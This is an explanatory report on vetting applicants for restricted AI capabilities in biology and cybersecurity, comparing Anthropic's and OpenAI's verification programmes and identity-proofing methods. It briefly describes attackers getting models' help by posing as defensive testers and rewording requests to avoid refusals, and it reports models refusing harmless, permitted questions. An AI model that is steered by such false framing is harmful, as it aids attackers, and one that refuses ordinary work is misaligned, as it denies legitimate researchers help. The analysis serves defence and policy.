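# Approving Access to High-Risk AI Capabilities When Credentials Cannot Be Verified

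## What an access approval decides, and when a credential is unverifiable

AI companies, and institutions that host AI tools for biology, restrict access to high-risk capabilities, such as designing pathogens or developing software exploits, that could cause severe harm in the wrong hands. Vaccine researchers and security engineers have legitimate uses for much the same capabilities, so the companies give access to applicants they have approved. The approving body is whoever makes that decision, whether a company, a tool's host, a government office or a committee. It relies on what applicants say about themselves and on supporting credentials, such as a passport or an employer's letter, but it cannot check some of the applicants' claims.

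Suppose a researcher asks an AI company for access to the biology functions that its model withholds from ordinary users. She writes that she works at an institute with a dozen staff and wants help with a diagnostic test for a livestock virus. The company's reviewers have never heard of the institute. She attaches a copy of her passport, which passes every check, and a letter from the institute's director. A reviewer finds the institute in a public register and writes to the address listed there to ask whether she is on the staff, but has received no answer after two weeks.

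The letter may be genuine and the director on leave, or a stranger may have written it. Institutions do sometimes fail to answer their own employees. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes one case at a US university. Lavinda held a 25-seat AI workspace for her research team and asked the university, as its policy required, whether the team could use it. The system issued a ticket automatically, but 18 days later she had no substantive reply. She notes that this does not show that the university rejected the request, or even that it had no answer internally. This is a single case, reported by the person who was waiting, and it concerned permission to use a tool, not anyone's employment. But it is enough to show that silence should not be read as a "no".

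### Why approval turns on the person

The harm from many biology requests depends on who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the wording. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone designing a vaccine needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make the antidote. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone who plans to fix the code or someone who plans to break in.

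A filter that sees only the text has to give everyone the same answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting trade-off between refusing risky prompts and answering harmless ones. It tested 52 language models on 542 expert-written prompts, of which 398 should be refused to the general public and 144 should be answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4% of the risky prompts, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. The trade-off was less severe for other models. Most of the other strict models still answered over 85% of the harmless prompts, many of which were deliberately close to the boundary. Between two runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while it answered almost as many of the harmless prompts as before.

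Better filters therefore help, but not with the 149 prompts in the risky set that concern dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse these prompts from the public and answer them for verified scientists under institutional oversight, which no filter can do from the prompt alone.

Letting users explain themselves in the chat is easy, but it does little to establish that a request is legitimate. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes giving three leading models two requests for identical actions with different opening words. All three models refused one request and carried out the other. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers behind that campaign presented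 their work to the model as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

Linder and colleagues conclude that a model should disregard stated purpose and weigh the technical content, including how far an answer would advance an attack and how often honest users ask for such a thing. This is a serious alternative to vetting people, and it needs no credentials. But it gives everyone who makes the same request the same answer, and Linder and colleagues name access tiers based on user verification as an extension. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that content inspection won't work for biological design tools because nobody can yet predict biological function reliably enough. They would have research institutions vouch for users instead. In cybersecurity, OpenAI now also puts less weight on what its models may do and more on who gets to use them, according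 to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

### Wybitul's access-control framework

Wybitul's four-part proposal combines information about what an output contains and who will receive it. The system refuses grey-zone requests by default, and users unlock particular kinds of knowledge by verifying themselves.

1. **Content categories.** The provider and experts in the field sort sensitive knowledge by topic and risk. Existing rules mostly list whole organisms or compounds, so the experts have to break these down. For a dangerous pathogen the pieces might be procurement, cultivation, purification and the use of special equipment, and the experts rate each piece by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends.
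2. **Required verification.** Each category gets its own entry condition. In Wybitul's illustration basic biology stays open, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and detail on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification. He puts the identity check at under $2 per user and expects it mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators.
3. **Classification of outputs.** While the model writes, a mechanism checks whether the text falls into a restricted category. The provider could train separate models for separate permissions, which is robust but would mean maintaining dozens of them. It could confine restricted knowledge to modules inside one model and watch for their activation, an idea that so far exists only in theory. Or it could run a separate classifier over the output. That is proven technology, but the classifier is sometimes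 less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the gap.
4. **Graduated responses.** If the match is clear and the user lacks permission, the system refuses and names the verification that would open the category. If the match is doubtful, it may let the model answer but log the exchange more closely and review the text before release. Repeat violations bring tighter limits.

The case for verification is strongest where models already refuse. Users who are refused today could choose to verify and get an answer, and nobody would be worse off. Where models answer freely today, the new check would burden honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a badly tuned system that demanded verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing safety filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5%.

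The 0.85% is a rough figure for one consumer product, taken from a keyword search over the topics of a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. (The same method gives 2.98% for biology of any kind.) It is also an average over all users, although people who ask about pathogens for work would meet the check repeatedly and most users would never see it.

Nobody has tested the framework. Wybitul calls it a high-level proposal and says that none of the methods for classifying outputs has been empirically validated for this task. His security argument is that attackers "would need legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting". If that is right, much of the attack would shift from prompting to the application process, and the framework would be only as strong as its credential checks. He acknowledges that some honest users will fail those checks because certifications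 do not exist everywhere, and he suggests manual approval for them in the interim. The researcher from the small institute would go to a human reviewer, with the letter still unanswered.

### Three claims, four states

Her application makes claims about who she is (identity), whom she works for (affiliation), and what she will do with the access (purpose). OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for organisations, asks for a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation with authority to apply, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. Other companies' programmes check these claims in different ways.

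The claims need to be assessed separately because evidence for one rarely supports another. A valid passport confirms the researcher's name but not who employs her. Confirming that she works at a real institute doesn't establish whether the institute has approved this project or knows about it.

To confirm a claim, a reviewer usually contacts the issuer, the organisation that produced the credential and can vouch for it. For the confirmation to be independent, the reviewer has to use a channel that the applicant did not supply and does not control. If the reviewer had called the number on the director's letter, a forger could have answered. After these checks, each claim is in one of four states.

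| State | The affiliation claim in the example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The institute replies from its registered address that she is on the staff | Accept this claim and go on to the others |
| Unverifiable | Nobody replies, and no other check settles the matter | Try other channels; if they fail too, decide under doubt |
| Contradicted | The institute replies that it has no such employee | Put the conflict to her and check her explanation independently |
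| Shown to be forged | The director states that he never wrote or authorised the letter | Withhold access, keep the evidence, re-examine everything else she sent |

An unverifiable claim is one that the available checks have neither confirmed nor contradicted, but reviewers can easily treat it as contradicted. Whether a claim is unverifiable depends on the reach of the checks as much as on the applicant. A large university with a staffed personnel office will seldom leave its people's claims unverifiable for long, but a twelve-person institute may do so every August. Treating an employer's silence as a denial penalises applicants for the size of their employer, while treating it as confirmation lets an impostor pass by naming an employer that does not answer. How much silence should change a reviewer's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true depends on how often genuine institutes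 of that kind reply.

A contradiction is evidence against the claim, but it can have an innocent cause. The office may have searched under a married name, or may keep no record of visiting researchers. The reviewer should tell the applicant about the conflict and seek separate confirmation of her explanation.

Forgery is different because somebody set out to deceive. Unless someone other than the applicant turns out to be responsible, her word can no longer be relied on. This matters most for purpose, where her word is a large part of the evidence. Forgery does not quite prove that the underlying claim is false, since an impatient employee might fake a letter that her director would have signed. It also does not always prove who did the faking, since an applicant may have got the document from an agent.

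Identity and affiliation are present facts that someone other than the applicant can know, but no issuer holds a record of what she will do next month. A reviewer can establish that her stated purpose is plausible by looking at her earlier publications, a grant for the project, a biosafety committee's approval, or whether the functions she requests suit a diagnostic test. Each of these shows that an honest project exists, but not that she will keep to it or use the access for nothing else. Marshall and colleagues list "the difficulty of verifying intent, not just identity" among the obstacles to access for verified scientists, along with shared credentials and spoofing.

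An approving body can never confirm a stated purpose in advance, although it may find evidence against it, such as a reply from the institute that it does no work on viruses, or forged supporting papers. If it insisted on confirming all three claims, it would have to refuse everyone. OpenAI's terms deal with this by making the stated purpose an obligation. Customers may use the access only for the activities in their approved application, and they must report material changes to what they submitted. Providing false or misleading information is a material breach of contract. These terms give the company grounds to act later, but no more information about the applicant when it decides whether to approve access.

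### False approval and false refusal

The two possible errors in a decision under doubt are a false approval, which grants access to someone whose claims are untrue, and a false refusal, which denies access to someone whose claims are true. Both are defined by whether the claims are true, regardless of the outcome. An impostor may do no damage, and a researcher who was honest when she applied may change her plans a year later.

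False refusals leave few traces because the genuine researcher gives up or goes elsewhere, and the approving body never learns that it was wrong. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create high friction for researchers with beneficial aims, and a refused applicant remains subject to those safeguards. A researcher's blog post, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), illustrates this friction. He and a colleague asked several models an ordinary clinical science question about how a chemical treatment for patient samples acts on mammalian cells. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Every other model in the comparison answered, and one that anyone can download answered well for five cents. This is an anecdote about a single prompt.

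Approving an impostor is dangerous to the extent that the restricted model offers more than they could get without applying. In tests by Marshall and colleagues, the downloadable model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. These figures do not make gatekeeping pointless. Marshall and colleagues counted whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or usable, and they judged that downloadable models still trailed the best closed ones. When only the restricted model has a capability, approving an impostor could cause severe and irreversible harm.

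Waiting for the institute's reply can still lead to one of the two errors. If the researcher is genuine, each week without a decision keeps her from having access just as a refusal would, but she has no reasons to answer and no decision to appeal.

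## How current access programmes check applicants

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve some cybersecurity and biology capabilities for approved applicants, and both publish part of their rules. The published rules are most detailed for cybersecurity, where Anthropic lists the evidence each kind of applicant should send. Both have published much less about biology. The rules also change quickly. Anthropic rewrote its cybersecurity programme on 6 October 2026 and had revised it again by the start of December.

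### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The programme lets verified security professionals use Claude models with fewer interruptions from the safeguards against cyberattacks. It began with a single level of access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic split it into three tiers in October and merged it with Project Glasswing, which had let selected partners use the company's Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. Everyday work, such as reviewing code or patching known flaws, needs no approval. The table lists the tiers as described on 2 December 2026 in *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page for applicants.

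| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection of attacks, checking and ranking of vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses), simulated attacks, development of exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
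| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of the testing team's or firm's record | Proof of authority to test such systems, and an account of the work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
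| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication and a seven-day limit on API keys (the codes that let software use the model). From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant authentication and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant authentication, a seven-day limit on API keys, company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
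| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer because of high demand | No set target |

Some activities stay off limits in every tier, among them extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack exercises, five times each, with the safeguards set for different kinds of user. Help Net Security reports that for a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the Defense Access tier, they intervened at some point in 46 attempts, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34. An impostor with Defense Access would therefore get little help in running a complete attack, while one with Red Team Access would get a great deal. The exercises provide less evidence about how an impostor might misuse the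 malware analysis and vulnerability work that Defense Access permits.

The evidence requirements rise with the stakes. For Defense Access an applicant verifies their identity or business, describes the work and accepts the terms. For Red Team Access, what Anthropic asks for depends on who is applying:

- A security testing firm needs one proof in its own name. It can be authority to assign numbers in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, or a recent credit there for finding one. Full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, also counts, as does a testing accreditation such as CREST.
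- A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also send a redacted statement of work, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months.
- A company's in-house team has to show that the company runs a security programme. The cybersecurity section of its latest annual report will do, as will a current certificate or report from an outside audit, or a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least 12 months. The team gives its name, its lead and its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certificates, published work or a redacted internal test report.
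- A government team supplies the same details, confirmation and record of work, but no proof of a security programme.

Matching one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval.

A reviewer can confirm most of an established firm's proofs without its help, because they sit in registers the firm does not control. A smaller firm's recent work is harder to confirm. Redaction may remove the name of the client, the only outsider who can confirm that the job took place, and the firm chooses who gives its client reference. The other requirements partly make up for this. A reviewer can check the firm's registration directly with the business register and its certificates with the issuer, and the one-year rule keeps out companies set up just to apply.

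Under Anthropic's general rules on evidence, applicants should also link to a source the company can check for itself, such as a public registry, a certification directory or an issuer's page. If no public link exists, they should upload the full, dated document. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, but it accepts the applicant's own website for some items, such as a description of the applicant's testing services. The name on the evidence must match the organisation or person under review.

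Uploaded documents are hard to verify when there is no public record to check them against, as with the director's letter in the earlier example. Anthropic accepts such documents but does not explain on its page whether reviewers contact the issuer. For the lowest tier, reviewers probably can't do so often, because the target time is two days. If an employer takes two weeks to answer, a reviewer who meets that target must rely on registers and on what the applicant sent.

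### What Anthropic takes on attestation

The security controls rest largely on attestation, meaning the applicant's formal statement that it has them. Anthropic can enforce a few itself because they are settings in its own product. In the Claude Console, where developers manage their use of the models, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the tier's requirements, and the two upper tiers work there only with API keys switched off. The Console also counts users, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, Anthropic suspends the programme's access in every workspace until the number comes down. The Console cannot show whether staff background checks took place, because they happen inside the applicant's organisation.

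Approval also extends to people whom Anthropic may never have checked. An owner or administrator of an organisation's account must submit a single application for the organisation. Its administrators then choose the users and can add more without applying again. In the upper tiers, they may add only members of the team named in the application, and everyone they add must meet the tier's security requirements. The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the damage that a mistaken approval or a careless administrator can do, but Anthropic still depends on the organisation to admit the right people.

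### When Anthropic does not approve

An applicant for an upper tier who qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. For example, a testing firm whose client reference is still unconfirmed can start on defensive work. An applicant that Anthropic turns down keeps access to the generally available models and any tier it obtained, and may apply again after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. The short wait suits an honest applicant who sent a poor document or applied from the wrong account. It also lets a dishonest applicant try again soon, and the page does not explain whether reviewers compare the new application with the old one.

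On 24 October an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed five considerations that could leave an organisation without access:

1. Its main business may fall outside defence, the purpose for which Anthropic built the programme.
2. Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
3. Its legal and regulatory environment may create a risk of diversion, or a risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access.
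4. It may primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, where Anthropic sees a higher risk that capabilities are passed on or repurposed.
5. It may have applied for a tier whose requirements it does not meet.

A programme can withhold access because it cannot verify an organisation's claims, even if it has not found that anyone lied. It can also refuse an organisation that has proved all its claims, because of where that organisation operates or whom it serves.

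The December version of the page no longer has this list. Other parts of the page still cover some of its points, including the verification of organisations and the stricter requirements for higher tiers, but not those about the legal environment or about military, intelligence and law enforcement customers. Anthropic may still apply the omitted points, but an applicant who read only the current page would not know to address them.

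Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access jointly with the US government. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. The page does not specify what the government checks, or who decides if the government and Anthropic disagree. The October version added that Anthropic was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

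### The identity check by Persona

Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona Identities, to check identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the applicant photographs an original, physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. The applicant may also have to take a live selfie, which helps tie the document to the person presenting it. The process usually takes less than five minutes.

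Persona does not accept photocopies, scans, screenshots, photos of a photo, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs. It also rejects student cards and employee badges, so the check produces no evidence of affiliation.

A failed check is weak evidence of deceit. Anthropic lists a blurry photo, an unreadable or expired document and a technical fault as possible causes, and says that better lighting or a different ID fixes most failures. Applicants get several attempts, and if these run out, they can fill in a form and Anthropic will look at the case. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal.

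OpenAI also uses Persona. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in July 2026 that individuals seeking OpenAI's cybersecurity access go through a government ID check, "know your customer" checks of the kind banks make, and a review of other signals such as the health of their device. OpenAI then decides for itself how much capability to allow.

### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

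OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, Cisco, CrowdStrike and NVIDIA. Anyone can easily confirm that such companies exist and what they do, so their participation doesn't show how the programme treats little-known applicants. OpenAI also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

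By the end of November the programme had become Daybreak Trusted Access, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and patch validation, and is open to enterprises, governments and individuals aged 18 or over. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI offers it only to approved businesses, although it notes that some individuals may have access as an exception. OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires approval in addition to Red.

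Every Anthropic tier includes the newest Mythos model, and the tier determines which safeguards apply to it. OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models get reduced safeguards. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. An independent researcher can therefore use Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity model for defensive work with fewer blocks, but faces the same safeguards as the public on OpenAI's newest Astra model.

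OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". No identity document can establish that ability. During a review, OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do, the workspace it will use and "verification or trust information". OpenAI's page does not list which documents count. An enterprise's administrator must approve its application, and a commercial contract does not guarantee access.

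OpenAI's most specific published requirements for individuals concern account security. Users need a paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security, and a hardware security key, which is a physical device used for signing in. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. When a user registers a new key, it sends signed information about the key's model, which OpenAI checks. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI can therefore confirm this control itself, whereas Anthropic accepts an organisation's word for many of the controls it requires. The key makes it harder for an outsider to take over an approved account, but it does not show whether the account's owner told the truth when applying.

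### Failed checks and a faulty one at OpenAI

An individual who fails OpenAI's verification may get another attempt. OpenAI tells applicants that if their account remains ineligible, its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Withholding these details makes it harder for impostors to learn how they were detected, but it can also leave genuine applicants unsure what to correct.

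Two posts on OpenAI's community forum report failed verification. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant says he passed the Persona check but then repeatedly saw a message that either his identity could not be verified or his account was ineligible. He says support told him it had no way to find out what was wrong, and that Anthropic's programme had verified him instantly. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April reports the same message after moving to a new account because the old one could not meet the new security requirement. Nobody has confirmed either report. These may be false refusals, technical faults or correct decisions made on undisclosed grounds, and the applicants could not tell which because the message combines two different outcomes.

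OpenAI has acknowledged a technical issue in its own verification process. It corrected the issue, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked the holders to apply again under the current requirements. It apologised and called the issue "our error", but did not publish the number of accounts or the nature of the fault. Asking the holders to reapply suggests that some had received access without a complete check, though OpenAI has not confirmed this on its page or said whether any of them were dishonest.

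### The biology programmes

Approval for cybersecurity work does not cover biology. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, so a scientist who wants access for biology has to apply elsewhere.

In late August 2026 Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, because its more capable Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development queries. A few days later *Made with Fable 5.1* announced Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Approved professionals use a Mythos model with safeguards designed for research and development, while all other safeguards stay in place. The first participants had already enrolled, but only a set of US organisations could use the model, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to admit more, including some abroad.

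By mid-November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* was inviting life sciences researchers to apply. None of these announcements specifies what evidence a scientist must supply, how Anthropic confirms an affiliation, or whether it asks for a biosafety committee's approval. They have no equivalent of the cybersecurity programme's detailed lists.

Anthropic's discounted subscription for scientists requires the applicant to be a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a research group) or to hold an equivalent post at an academic or nonprofit institution. Once verified, they can add the researchers in their lab, so Anthropic relies on the head of a lab to say who belongs to it. The subscription does not unlock restricted biology capabilities, so admitting the wrong person mainly costs the company money.

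OpenAI's special access programme for life sciences, as the company described it in July 2026, is for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. The researcher with the unanswered letter cannot get access through this programme unless her twelve-person institute has a service agreement, even if her letter is genuine.

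### What the companies confirm and what they take on trust

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Persona check of a physical government ID, sometimes with a live selfie | Persona check for individuals, plus other signals; enterprises may go through a separate intake |
| Affiliation | Legal name, address and registration number; an account owner or administrator applies, using the organisation's email domain where it has one | An enterprise administrator submits the application; OpenAI may ask about the organisation |
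| Purpose | Description of the work; for Red Team Access, a record of past work or standing in the field | Description of the intended work; a promise to test only systems that the user owns or has permission to test |
| Security controls | Mostly attestation; the product enforces key settings and user limits | For individuals, a hardware key that OpenAI checks; for GPT-6 Cyber, a security setup that OpenAI verifies |
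| After an unsuccessful application | Any lower tier for which the applicant qualifies; a new application after seven days | Another attempt if the system offers one; support staff cannot override the result |

Both companies do less to confirm an applicant's purpose than any other claim. Red Team applicants with in-house teams tell Anthropic that someone with authority approves every test, and Daybreak users promise to stay within their permissions. According to Anthropic's page, only applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test the kind of system in question. A record of past work helps, since a firm with years of published research has a reputation to lose. But a CVE credit shows an ability to find vulnerabilities, which a capable attacker also has.

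Both companies deal with the weakest affiliation claims by excluding people who have no organisation behind them. A skilled independent penetration tester cannot apply for the higher tier at either company, whatever evidence they have. The rule spares reviewers some difficult decisions and gives the company an organisation to hold responsible, but it also shuts out honest people who work alone.

The companies differ most in how much they disclose to applicants. A small firm can use Anthropic's lists to gather the right evidence before it applies, but an impostor can also use them to learn what to produce. Anthropic limits this risk by preferring public registers, because copying a certificate does not add the impostor's name to the issuer's directory. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer, so an impostor has less to work from, but outsiders also find it harder to judge whether a refusal was reasonable.

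Neither company's programme pages give the number of applications, the share reviewers reject, or how often a decision later proved wrong. Anthropic has published figures on the benefits of access. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. That is a strong argument for giving defenders these tools, but the figures don't include how many impostors were approved or how many genuine defenders were refused.

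Companies would find it hard to calculate a true error rate because they rarely learn that a person they refused was honest. They could report simpler figures, such as how many rejected applicants succeed when they reapply with better evidence, in Anthropic's case, or how many of the people asked to reverify passed the second time, in OpenAI's. The first figure would miss everyone who gave up after one refusal, and the second would not distinguish honest people who never reapplied from impostors who also never reapplied.

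## Checking identity, affiliation and purpose step by step

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about what applicants should send than about what reviewers do with it. An approving body that has to write its own procedure can ask the same five questions of any credential, whether it is a passport, a certificate or an employer's letter:

1. **Is it unaltered?** Someone may have changed a date or a job title on a genuine document.
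2. **Did the named issuer produce it?** A file that nobody has altered may still be an invention from start to finish.
3. **Is it still valid?** It may have expired, or the facts may have changed since the issuer wrote it.
4. **Does it belong to the person presenting it?** The applicant may be using someone else's document.
5. **Does it support the access requested?** A true statement may have no bearing on the request.

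Suppose a virologist sends a letter from the head of a hospital laboratory confirming that he is a staff scientist there. The reviewer finds the hospital's number in a public directory, reaches the head of the laboratory and goes through the letter with her.

| Question | What the reviewer learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered? | The text matches the copy in her files | Pass |
| From the named issuer? | She wrote and signed it | Pass |
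| Still valid? | She wrote it 14 months ago, and his contract has since ended | Fail |
| His own? | The name and date of birth match his passport and her staff records | Pass |
| Supports the access? | She wrote it for a visa application and knows of no project that needs the functions he has requested | Fail |

A reviewer who looked only for signs of forgery would have found nothing wrong. The two failures also don't prove that the virologist lied, since he may have moved to another laboratory and sent the letter he already had.

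The reviewer can save time by starting with the fifth question, which takes only a careful reading of the letter. If the letter would not support the request even when taken as true, the applicant needs to send something else. The issuer also needs to confirm the actual text the reviewer has, so it is not enough for a director to remember "writing something for her".

### Reaching the issuer independently

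The reviewer in this example took the telephone number from a directory, not the letterhead. The applicant supplies everything in an application, including the letterhead, the link to the employer's website and the referee's mobile number. If the reviewer uses those contact details, an impostor's helper will confirm the claim just as a genuine employer would, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the confirmation.

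Contact details are more reliable when they come from a government business register, a funder's public list of grants, a professional body's directory, or the reviewer's own earlier correspondence with the institution. A web search alone is weaker because anyone can put up a website under a plausible name. The reviewer should look for a second source that gives the same web domain.

The applicant can still help by asking her personnel office to expect the inquiry, which may be the quickest way to get an answer from a small institute. But the reviewer must send the question and receive the reply through the channel he found himself. If the reply comes from an unfamiliar address, he should confirm it through the original address before relying on it. He should also ask open questions, such as "What is her post, and when did she start?", because the office has to look her up to answer. Someone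 could say yes to "Can you confirm that she works there?" without checking.

### Identity and the NIST proofing levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues guidelines on identity checks for federal agencies, which other organisations may adopt voluntarily. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, define identity proofing as establishing, to some degree of assurance, a relationship between a person using an online service and a real-life person. Four of the outcomes they expect bear directly on an application:

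- **Resolution:** the claimed identity corresponds to one unique person among those the service deals with.
- **Evidence validation:** the documents are genuine and accurate.
- **Attribute validation:** the core details about the person are correct.
- **Verification:** the applicant is the genuine owner of the documents and details.

A thief with a stolen passport could satisfy the first three, because the passport is real and its details are correct. Only verification, such as comparing the applicant's face with the photograph, would catch the thief.

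The guidelines set three levels of assurance, each building on the requirements of the one below. Checks at Levels 1 and 2 can take place remotely or on site, with or without a staff member attending. Level 3 checks must take place on site with a staff member attending, either in the same room or through a kiosk. A check that an applicant completes at home with a phone, such as the Persona check described earlier, therefore cannot reach Level 3.

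An approving body has to decide whether any of its tiers justifies on-site proofing. It would help against injected or forged video, a weakness of remote checks that the guidelines address in separate requirements. But it would also shut out honest applicants who live far from a site, and it would make the reviewer surer only of the applicant's name, which is not in doubt for the researcher at the small institute.

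Some honest people cannot complete the ordinary process at any level. Temoshok and colleagues address this with rules on redress, trusted referees and applicant references. The identity service trains trusted referees to handle exceptional cases, and applicant references are people who vouch for the applicant.

### What a cryptographic signature adds

A cryptographically signed credential lets a reviewer confirm who issued it without contacting the issuer. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the credential's exact content, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the credential has changed, and a forger without the secret key cannot make a signature that passes.

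The reviewer can therefore answer the first two questions in seconds with one signature check, without waiting for anyone at the issuer to respond. The reviewer still has to look at the expiry date and find out whether the issuer has revoked the credential. The applicant has to show that the credential is hers, for instance by entering a PIN or matching a photograph. A valid signature also does not show that the credential's content supports the access requested.

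The public key also has to come from a source independent of the application, because anyone can generate a key pair and label it with an institute's name.

A signature also depends on the software around it. In *Why a strong credential is only the start of the trust chain*, Patishman discusses a reported vulnerability in software used with Belgium's eID, a national chip card for reaching public services and signing documents. He stresses that the flaw is not evidence that anyone broke the card or its cryptography. But a login also relies on the software that runs the card, the service that validates it and passes on the result, and the application that then grants access. A fault in any of these can undermine the whole transaction. Patishman is an executive at Regula, which sells identity verification, so he has an interest in persuading organisations to add more layers of checking, though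 his point about the chain does not depend on that interest.

The approving body should run the signature check itself, on software that it keeps up to date. A screenshot of the applicant's own program reporting a valid signature is not enough, because the applicant could fake the screenshot.

### Affiliation: registers and email addresses

Verifying an affiliation means checking that the institution exists and that the applicant currently belongs to it. Public registers help mainly with the first check. A business register gives an institute's legal name and address, and sometimes its directors, but rarely its staff. Registration is also weak evidence of an institution's quality. Some registers largely repeat what an organisation has filed about itself, so an entry is better evidence when it is several years old and outside bodies, such as funders, have dealt with the institution since.

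An institutional email address helps the reviewer check affiliation. The reviewer sends a code to an address at the institution's domain, and the applicant enters it in the application form. This shows that the applicant can read mail there, but not that she is an employee, because students, contractors, visitors and retired staff may also have addresses, and someone may have broken into the account. A twelve-person institute may use a commercial mail service and have no domain of its own. To learn the applicant's current post, the reviewer still needs an answer from someone at the institution.

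### When institutions vouch for their researchers

Feldman and colleagues would shift most of this work to researchers' institutions. A researcher who wants to use a biological AI tool would apply through her employer instead of directly to the tool's host. The employer would confirm her identity and role, judge whether the proposed use is legitimate, and check that she is not on a government exclusion list. The host would rely on these checks and grant access if the employer was on the host's list of trusted institutions.

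Each host would decide whom to trust and set stricter requirements for riskier models. It might ask whether the institution has a biosafety committee, which reviews work with hazardous organisms, or receives federal research money that comes with oversight. The institution's compliance history and existing dealings with the host would also count. The threshold could be fairly low for a small protein model, while a model that designs whole genomes might be open only to institutions with demonstrated oversight. Some people would be barred even if their employer vouched for them, including anyone on the US sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws.

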